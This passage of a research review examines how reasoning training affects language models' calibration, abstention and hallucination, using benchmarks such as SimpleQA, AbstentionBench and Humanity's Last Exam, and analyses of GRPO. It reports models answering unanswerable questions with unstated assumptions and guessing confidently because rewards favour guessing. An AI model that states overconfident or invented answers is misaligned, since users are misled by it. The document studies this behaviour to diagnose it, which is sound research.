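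They recommend that developers report abstention and calibration alongside accuracy. This is good advice whatever the cause, since nobody could detect the selection effect from accuracy and ECE alone. But their table marks fewer abstentions as better, which is a strange choice in a paper about the harm of overconfident answers, because fewer abstentions are an improvement only if enough of the new answers are right.

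### When the prompt allows "I don't know"

Zhao and colleagues gave models explicit permission to decline, telling most of them to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". They didn't measure stated confidence, so their results concern a model's decision to answer, which depends on both its confidence and how much confidence it requires. These are their results for 800 SimpleQA questions, with the last two columns calculated from the published ones:

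| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| | Low effort | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| | 256 tokens | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 5% |
| | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 4.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% | 8% |
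| | On | 3.4% | 33.1% | 63.5% | 9% |

With thinking on, GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini answered many more questions but was hardly more reliable when it did. Both Qwen3 models declined to answer more often, the reverse of what Zeng and colleagues found after distillation. Thinking therefore doesn't by itself make models decline less often. The prompt and the training both seem to matter.

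Beyond this first step, more thinking rarely helped. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA, on questions that combine several facts, and on FACTS Parametric, whose questions were selected to be difficult for open models (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). Accuracy rose consistently with more thinking for only a few models, and most of the changes in the number of wrong answers came from models declining more or fewer questions. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points, and 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors at high effort, but in 93.1% of the cases where it avoided an error, it declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

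Zhao's team attribute the extra errors to confirmation bias, in which a model invents details to support an early guess. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b first writes "maybe in 2005", then that it is "fairly sure", and its answer is wrong. As further evidence, they report that wrong answers first appear 17.2% of the way through SimpleQA traces at high effort, compared with 45.7% at low effort. This comparison is less persuasive than it looks because the high-effort traces were over eight times as long. At high effort, the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort, and much more text followed it.

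### Knowing more and guessing more

The same trade-off has appeared between generations of reasoning models. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 was more accurate than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people (59% compared with 47%), but also hallucinated more (33% compared with 16%). The smaller o4-mini did worse than both, with an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong.

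If both rates are shares of all questions, as the figures suggest, o1 declined 37% of them and o3 declined 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. But o1 is also a reasoning model, so this comparison can't show that reasoning training caused the rise in hallucinations.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes this kind of guessing. It has 6,000 questions, written using an automated system, and models are told to answer only if confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer.

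In November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which works out to a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Llama 3.1 405B, an older chat model, beat reasoning models such as Kimi K2 Thinking.

Scores have since risen a lot. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which removed questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score implies that it answers 22% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. When they answer, Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore right about 76% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon about 93%.

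These figures show that a reasoning model can be selective about factual questions, but they compare different models, so they don't show that thinking made it selective. A low hallucination rate isn't enough to show that either, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly everything it doesn't know. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

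Newer models aren't always more selective about which questions they answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### Answers with search

Extended thinking can help more when the model has a search tool, because the model can find evidence that it never stored. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires finding obscure information. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 points.

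With search, a model can check a date it recalls against a document, much as it can check a solution by substituting it into the equation. Results from assistants that search the web therefore can't show whether a model can identify its own recall errors without looking anything up. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask models to state their confidence in either setting, so it is also unclear whether stated confidence improves along with accuracy when a model can search.

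## Overconfidence on very hard and unanswerable questions

Models trained to reason by imitating long traces become less likely to decline questions that are unanswerable as written. On very hard questions that do have answers, the calibration error of models' stated confidence has fallen since early 2025, but mostly because models now answer more of them correctly.

The right response depends on what makes the question difficult. Some questions have an answer that the model can't find. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert questions, includes one about how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports. A model that doesn't know the answer can still give its best guess, as long as it states low confidence.

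Other questions leave out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, who asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight, because stating a dose with 10% confidence wouldn't help. A question can also rest on a false premise. If asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, the model should point out that leopards don't have wings.

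*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes failures of this kind as answering a different question from the one the user asked. For example, a model might make up a dog's weight and then give the right dose for that weight. ECE and AUROC aren't very useful here because no answer is right, so researchers count how often models abstain.

### Abstention before and after reasoning training

Kirichenko's team at Meta tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked necessary information or rested on false premises. Others had unknown answers, asked for opinions, were unclear, or depended on facts that had changed since training. The team made unanswerable versions of GSM8K, GPQA and the mathematical parts of MMLU by deleting everything before the final question. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention,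 and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

The main measure was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. The table shows averages across the datasets, with accuracy on answerable questions for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 0.75 | 0.71 |
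| s1.1-32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Tülu 3 70B, before RLVR | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after RLVR | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before RLVR | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after RLVR | 0.75 | 0.51 |

R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B started as the chat models listed above them, and fine-tuning on reasoning traces lowered their recall by 20 and 28 points, respectively. The paper's abstract reports the average of these, 24 points, as a 24% drop. Recall also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on.

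The evidence against reinforcement learning is much weaker. RLVR lowered recall by only one or two points in the Tülu 3 models, although their RLVR stage was far smaller than R1's. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reinforcement learning, scored only three points below GPT-4o, but the models may differ in many other ways.

Two features of the test probably made the reasoning models look worse. The researchers inserted "Final Answer:" after s1.1's trace, a cue to answer that the chat models didn't get. The judge also didn't read the traces, so doubts expressed only there could not count as abstention. Chat models do their working in the response itself, where the judge could count any doubts. This scoring is fair for users who read only the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model detected the problem.

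A larger thinking budget generally didn't improve recall. When the team raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved, but recall stayed flat on the GSM8K questions and fell on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed a similar pattern on the GPQA and MMLU questions. For o1, recall on GPQA was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. GPQA-Diamond is small, and the team used only the questions that had context to delete, so much of that variation may be chance. On the other two sets, o1's recall changed by no more than three points.

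### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Reasoning models often express doubt in their traces and then give a definite answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge also read the traces, recall rose. But precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, fell, especially for s1.1, because the models also expressed doubt about questions they could answer. Doubt in a trace is therefore only a rough sign that the model has recognized an unanswerable question.

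*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

More recent models still have this problem, according to Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions on questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, which removes one needed quantity from school-level word problems. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their trace to identify missing information, yet their traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

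The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the instruction-tuned models did better on the unanswerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this contrast to reasoning training. Some of the contrast could reflect the reasoning models' higher accuracy on answerable questions, which widens the gap even if abstention stays the same.

They also ran a small study with people and kept data from 83 participants. The participants recognized unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

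### A problem with a missing condition

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied how ordinary RLVR affects abstention in mathematics. One of their examples starts from a solvable competition problem. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and then erases one. The remaining numbers average $35\frac{7}{17}$, or $602/17$, and the task is to find the erased number.

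Suppose there were $n$ numbers, starting with $a$. The erased number is the original total minus the total that remains:

$$x = na + \frac{n(n-1)}{2} - \frac{602}{17}(n-1)$$

The remaining total is a whole number, so $n-1$ must be a multiple of 17. The erased number must also have been on the board, so it lies between $a$ and $a+n-1$. Only four cases satisfy both conditions:

| Numbers on the board | How many | Erased number |
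|---|---|---|
| 27 to 44 | 18 | 37 |
| 18 to 52 | 35 | 21 |
| 10 to 61 | 52 | 40 |
| 1 to 69 | 69 | 7 |

If the list begins with 1, the answer is 7. Song's team removed that condition, so all four answers are possible. After ordinary RLVR, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its algebra was correct, but nothing in the question justified the assumption.

A model trained partly on unanswerable problems replied "I don't know", which the researchers counted as correct. But the reason in its trace, that infinitely many combinations fit, is false. A model can evidently learn when to abstain without fully working out why. A more useful reply would have listed the four possibilities or asked where the numbers began.

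### Training on unanswerable problems

Song and colleagues produced such problems in bulk by having o3-mini alter problems from a collection of about 40,000, mostly from competitions. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentioned, or remove the question itself. It could leave a problem alone if no change would be plausible. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% of the altered problems unanswerable.

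They then trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, instructing them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. They rewarded only correct answers, so a guess might be rewarded, but abstaining on a solvable problem never could be.

With training, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP fell from 0.30 to 0.08, and refusals fell substantially for the other models too. The models were already poor at abstaining before training, when their average refusal rates across three sets of unanswerable questions were between 0 and about 0.2.

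In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table shows refusal rates on UMWP and on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions, and accuracy on two sets of solvable problems. Each cell lists the figure for ordinary training first, then the figure for the 10% mix.

| Model | UMWP refusals | SelfAware refusals | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
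|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

The three larger models abstained far more than they had before any reinforcement learning. The smallest needed a mix of 30%, which raised its average refusal rate to about 0.9. Scores on solvable problems fell by 0 to 5 points on GSM8K and 3 to 10 points on AMC 2023, a competition with only 40 problems. Part of that drop may come from faulty training problems, since about one in eight may have rewarded the model for refusing something it could have solved.

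Song and colleagues conclude from the SelfAware results that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The mathematics results support a version of this claim, because the models refused unanswerable problems and still solved most of the problems they had solved before. The factual results don't support it, because the team tested only unanswerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored 1.00.

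### When a reasonable assumption counts as a failure

Suppose a model answers the blackboard problem with "Assuming the numbers begin with 1, the answer is 7." Song's team would count this as a hallucination, because they accepted only "I don't know". The judge in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) would probably count it as an abstention, because its instructions list making assumptions among the acceptable responses. AbstentionBench's instructions are nearly the same but don't list assumptions. They do accept answers with enough caveats, so its judge might or might not count this one as an abstention. Some reported failures to abstain may therefore be answers that a user would find helpful, but an unstated assumption, like the 18 numbers, fails all of these standards.

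The format of a question can also discourage abstention. In AbstentionBench, models almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions with the patient's details removed. Given a list of options, a model may reasonably treat the question as an exam item and choose the most likely option. Chat models almost never abstained either, so the result is weak evidence about how reasoning affects abstention.

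Clearer instructions help both kinds of model. Kirichenko's team used a system prompt to tell models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or made a false assumption. The models abstained more often, without a significant loss of precision. In the factual tests by Zhao and colleagues, which also allowed models to decline, the two Qwen3 models declined more often with thinking on. But prompts don't fully solve the problem, which appeared in Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests even though they had warned their models that information might be missing.

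Their remedy was a training reward that penalizes any reasoning after the model has established whether it has the information it needs. In four small reasoning models, this improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened traces by 44%, while the models kept their ability to answer. The training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of questions.

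Some 2026 models abstain much more readily, at least on factual questions. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon declined to answer about nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right. But those questions all have answers, so the result doesn't show how well the model recognizes missing information or false premises.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

For questions that have answers but are extremely hard, the best-known figures come from Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and reported the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

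$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

RMS calibration error gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does, because it squares them. If half the answers fall in bins with a 10-point gap and half in bins with a 50-point gap, the ECE is 30 points and the RMS error is 36. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, so mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus RMS error.

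The table compares the models that Phan and colleagues tested in early 2025 with later ones. The later figures come from Scale AI, which helped create the exam. They are listed in the May 2026 version of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* and in an earlier version from February. The results for R1 and o3-mini cover only questions without images.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS error | Upper limit on mean confidence (%) |
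|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat) | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 | 73 | 82 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 13.4 | 80 | 93 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |

Apart from R1, the early reasoning models were hardly better calibrated than GPT-4o. From o1 to GPT-5.4 Pro, calibration error fell by 45 points while accuracy rose by 36, so about four-fifths of the fall would be expected even if confidence had not changed. From o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by more than the error fell, so there is no sign of greater caution.

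The same pattern holds across the 53 models that have both an accuracy and a calibration error on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The correlation between the two, calculated from the leaderboard, is −0.83. Each extra point of accuracy goes with about one point less calibration error, as would be expected if confidence stayed the same. The top-ranked model, with an accuracy of 54.8%, still has a calibration error of 39.

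Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answers 80.2% of the questions in HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Even if it reported 90% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be only about 10 points.

But models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. Among the five leaderboard models with accuracies between 19% and 22%, calibration error ranges from 34 to 72. The second-ranked model has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20, so its mean confidence can't be above about 67%. Higher accuracy explains about three-fifths of its improvement in calibration error over o1, and the rest must come from more suitable confidence.

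### Why the exam exaggerates overconfidence

The way Phan and colleagues chose their questions makes models look more overconfident than they are in general. They rejected any exact-answer question that leading models got right, and any multiple-choice question on which those models did better than chance. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that states 80% confidence on 100 questions would get 80 right. On an exam that kept only the 20 it got wrong, the same model would have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. Looking only at questions that a model misses at every effort level creates the same problem. The effect is strongest for the models used for filtering, but a newer model that makes similar mistakes will also look more overconfident than it is.

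Errors in the answer key add to the apparent overconfidence. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and retested Gemini 3 Pro. On the full exam, the model's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45. The sum of accuracy and calibration error changed by less than a point in both cases, so the model was probably about as confident as before. The original key had marked many of its correct answers wrong.

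Calibration error on the exam also doesn't measure how often models make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could invent every answer and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence each time.

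## What outcome-based reinforcement learning does to uncertainty

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reward for expressing doubt, and it usually makes the model's token probabilities more extreme. The calibration error of the model's stated confidence usually falls because accuracy rises, but studies have found conflicting results on whether that confidence gets better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

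### Guessing costs nothing

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question and gets one right by luck. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, GRPO gives the lucky attempt a score of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. An attempt that ends in "I don't know" gets the same −0.26 as a confident wrong answer. The update therefore makes the lucky guess more likely and abstaining less likely.

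GRPO provides no training signal on a question when every attempt fails, so the reward doesn't directly discourage abstaining on questions the model never gets right. The tendency to answer them has to generalize from other questions, and it evidently does. When Song and colleagues trained models only on solvable problems, the models became much less likely to refuse unanswerable ones.

The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in ordinary RLVR pushes down the confidence of a wrong answer. Nothing directly pushes it up either. If a model writes its answer and then "90%", the answer has already determined the reward, which would be the same for any other number. Averaged over many attempts, the updates therefore have no direct effect on the number. Training can still change stated confidence indirectly, by changing the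 trace and the weights that produce the number, but we can't tell from the reward in which direction.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes a similar argument about benchmarks. It proves that when a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, however low the model's confidence in its answer. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, the first abstains and the second guesses, getting 4 right. The first scores 60 and the second scores 64. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this kind of scoring. Developers who choose between versions of a model by these scores will tend to pick the one that guesses, even if they never train on the benchmarks.

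The paper's remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, which lowers the guesser's score to 28, and 9 points at a threshold of 90%. Jurayj and colleagues' penalties follow the same break-even rule, but here the model is told the penalty before it answers.

Neither argument fully explains overconfidence. A model could guess every time and state 10% confidence without lowering its training reward or benchmark scores. The incentive to guess is therefore a better explanation for why models abstain less than for why they claim to be sure.

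### Why probability concentrates on rewarded answers

RLVR also tends to lower the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consistently found that entropy dropped sharply early in training when they did nothing to prevent it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports a typical case in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

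In an invented example of how this happens, a model can write three traces for a question, two of which are right. A standard policy-gradient update changes each trace's raw score in proportion to the trace's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward (0.9 here). The table shows one large update.

| Trace | Reward | Probability before | Change in raw score | Probability after |
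|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.66 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | −0.45 | 0.05 |

Traces A and B receive the same reward, but A gets twice the boost because the model writes it twice as often. B becomes slightly less likely even though it is correct. The entropy over the three traces falls from 0.90 to 0.78.

If the rare trace had been the only right one, boosting it would have raised entropy at first. Cui and colleagues' summary in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for a training library, explains that rewarding likely choices lowers entropy and rewarding rare ones raises it. In their experiments, the first effect was nearly always stronger, so entropy kept falling.

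Cui's team also fitted a formula linking benchmark performance $R$ to entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its ceiling, $b - a$, when entropy reaches zero. They conclude that models gain performance by losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that performance can improve without this loss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and in one run they added a reward for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Entropy stayed near that level, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising until it passed that of the run without the added reward.

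Low entropy doesn't always mean poor performance either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, but the 7B model trained that way still solved 71.0% of MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the best method tested. In one run of a method designed to preserve entropy, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the responses grew until they hit the token limit.

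How far entropy falls depends on ordinary training settings. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the start of a batch. For a token with a probability of 1%, that limit is only about 1.2%, which makes it hard for rare alternatives to become common. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 28%, entropy rose instead of collapsing. More varied training problems also helped preserve entropy, as did making fewer updates per batch under the default limit.

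### Collapse is possible but not required

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for correctness. They state as a proposition that, unless training explicitly rewards entropy, every reward-maximizing solution assigns probability 1 to a single correct trace.

The proposition is false as stated. If traces A and B are both correct, a model that writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gets a reward of 1 on every attempt, just like a model that always writes A. The proof relies on a linear programming theorem that at least one of the best solutions lies at a corner of the set of possible solutions, which here means one trace with a probability of 1. The theorem doesn't rule out equally good solutions elsewhere, and according to the paper's own appendix,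 any distribution over correct traces achieves the same reward.

The drift in the three-trace example is a better reason to expect concentration. But this drift is proportional to the model's chance of failing, so it weakens as wrong traces become rare. A training run that ends at a reasonable point can leave a mixture of correct traces.

A model can also collapse onto one trace without becoming overconfident. Suppose traces A and B reach the same right answer by different methods. A model that has stopped writing trace C gives that answer every time, so its agreement is 1.0 and its accuracy is 100%. It is perfectly calibrated on that question whether it uses both methods or only one.

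When the model can't tell which answer is right, the reward favours only the most likely one, and agreement reaches 1.0 even though that answer may well be wrong. Ma and colleagues add that a model with very concentrated probabilities will keep them concentrated when the question changes slightly, even if the right answer changes too. This is plausible and would produce confident mistakes on new questions, but we can't tell from this argument how common those mistakes are.

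Some concentration could improve calibration. Training that raised agreement would at first reduce calibration error in the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfident when reasoning through mathematics problems. It would cause overconfidence only if agreement then overtook accuracy. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that the advantage of RLVR models over base models often shrinks when both get the same number of attempts. This suggests that much of RLVR's effect is to raise the probability of answers the model could already produce.

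### What lower entropy does to token probabilities

Jin and colleagues tested directly whether entropy affects confidence, which they measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. Before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller.

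They then repeated the training with a small reward or penalty for entropy. The penalty, which speeds up the collapse, strengthened both effects. The reward weakened them, and doubling it weakened them further. Because the team changed only the entropy term, these results are better evidence of a causal link than a correlation within a single run.

The evidence still does not show that calibration gets worse. The average token probability over a whole solution doesn't estimate the chance that the answer is right, so comparing it with accuracy wouldn't mean much. A narrower gap between right and wrong responses also does not necessarily make wrong answers harder to spot. Suppose right and wrong responses average −0.30 and −0.40 before training, with a typical spread of 0.10 within each group. If training moves the averages to −0.03 and −0.04 and shrinks the spread to 0.01, the gap shrinks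 to a tenth of its size but AUROC stays about the same. Jin and colleagues show the distributions but do not report AUROC or ECE.

### How GRPO's normalization distorts predictions of chance events

GRPO has a further problem when a model predicts events that involve chance. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability that an event would happen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If the model outputs 0.8, the reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22 when the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 when it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probability earns the highest reward on average.

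GRPO undoes this property when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the true chance is 70% and a group contains the predictions 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, all scored against the same outcome. The table gives their rewards and the average score GRPO assigns them, with and without the division.

| Prediction | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average score without division | Average score with division |
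|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.012 | +0.45 |

Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation changes the best-scoring prediction from the true probability of 0.7 to an overconfident 0.8. Before the division, the rewards vary much more when the event doesn't happen (a standard deviation of 0.28) than when it does (0.12). Under a proper scoring rule, this difference penalizes overconfidence, and the division removes it.

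A short calculation shows how far this can go. Let $p$ be the true chance, and suppose the predictions in a group cluster closely around $c$, with a small standard deviation $s$. Raising one prediction by a small amount $d$ changes its reward by about $d/c$ if the event happens and $-d/(1-c)$ if it doesn't. Without the division, the average change is

$$d\left(\frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c}\right)$$

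which is zero when $c = p$, so training settles at the true chance. The standard deviations of the rewards are about $s/c$ when the event happens and $s/(1-c)$ when it doesn't. Dividing by them gives

$$\frac{d}{s}\bigl(p - (1-p)\bigr) = \frac{d}{s}(2p-1)$$

The current prediction $c$ cancels out, so GRPO keeps pushing the prediction up when the true chance is above 50% and down when that chance is below 50%, regardless of the prediction's current value. The same cancellation happens with the Brier score, for which Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in simulations.

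Their experiments match this closely. In the simplest one, a tiny model predicted 10,000 simulated outcomes from 20 categories, each with its own random chance. GRPO drove every prediction to the lowest or highest value allowed, 0.01 or 0.99. Chances above 50% average about 75%, so predicting 0.99 for all of them overstates them by about 0.24 on average, which is close to the reported ECE of 0.239.

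They also trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes.

| Algorithm | Simulated outcomes: ECE | AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
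| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO compares each reward with the average reward of the other attempts, and PPO compares it with a prediction from a second network. Neither divides by the spread of the group's rewards, and both stayed well calibrated. The algorithms were almost equally accurate when the researchers counted any prediction above 50% as a yes, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. GRPO's score on validation data began to fall early in the gene experiment, so stopping training sooner would probably have limited the damage.

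Ma's and Jin's teams cite this work alongside their own results in mathematics, but its derivation doesn't apply to mathematics, where each problem has a fixed answer and ordinary RLVR rewards the model only for finding it. The division multiplies the score of every attempt in a group by the same positive number, so it doesn't favour one attempt over another. It only gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In the question with one lucky guess in 16, it makes the guess's score about four times as large. This could strengthen the habit of guessing, but Bereket and Leskovec did not test whether it does.

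### One training run, two confidence signals

Ma and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of confidence before and after ordinary RLVR. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on mathematics problems. They report that mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and that positive calibration error (PCE), which covers only the confidence bins where the model is overconfident, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

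These PCE figures are for sequence probability, which combines the probabilities of the generated tokens. The paper's text presents them as 2024 AIME results, but they match the average over five sets of mathematics problems in its main table. The table also includes stated confidence. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is an upper limit on mean confidence.

| Signal | Model | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
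|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Before GRPO | 0.490 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 | 0.80 |
| | After GRPO | 0.604 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 | 0.85 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 | 0.90 |
| | After GRPO | 0.574 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 | 0.95 |

ECE fell for both signals, and PCE fell for stated confidence. The paper's claim that RLVR worsens calibration error therefore depends on PCE for sequence probability. Under the paper's formula, PCE adds up some of the same terms as ECE, so it can never be larger. Yet after GRPO, PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. The team probably divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by the total number of answers.

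A measure like that can rise even when overconfidence falls. Suppose half of a model's answers are 10 points overconfident and half are 50 points overconfident, so the average gap is 30 points. If training removes the smaller gap and reduces the larger one to 45 points, only the worse half is still overconfident and counted, so the average rises to 45.

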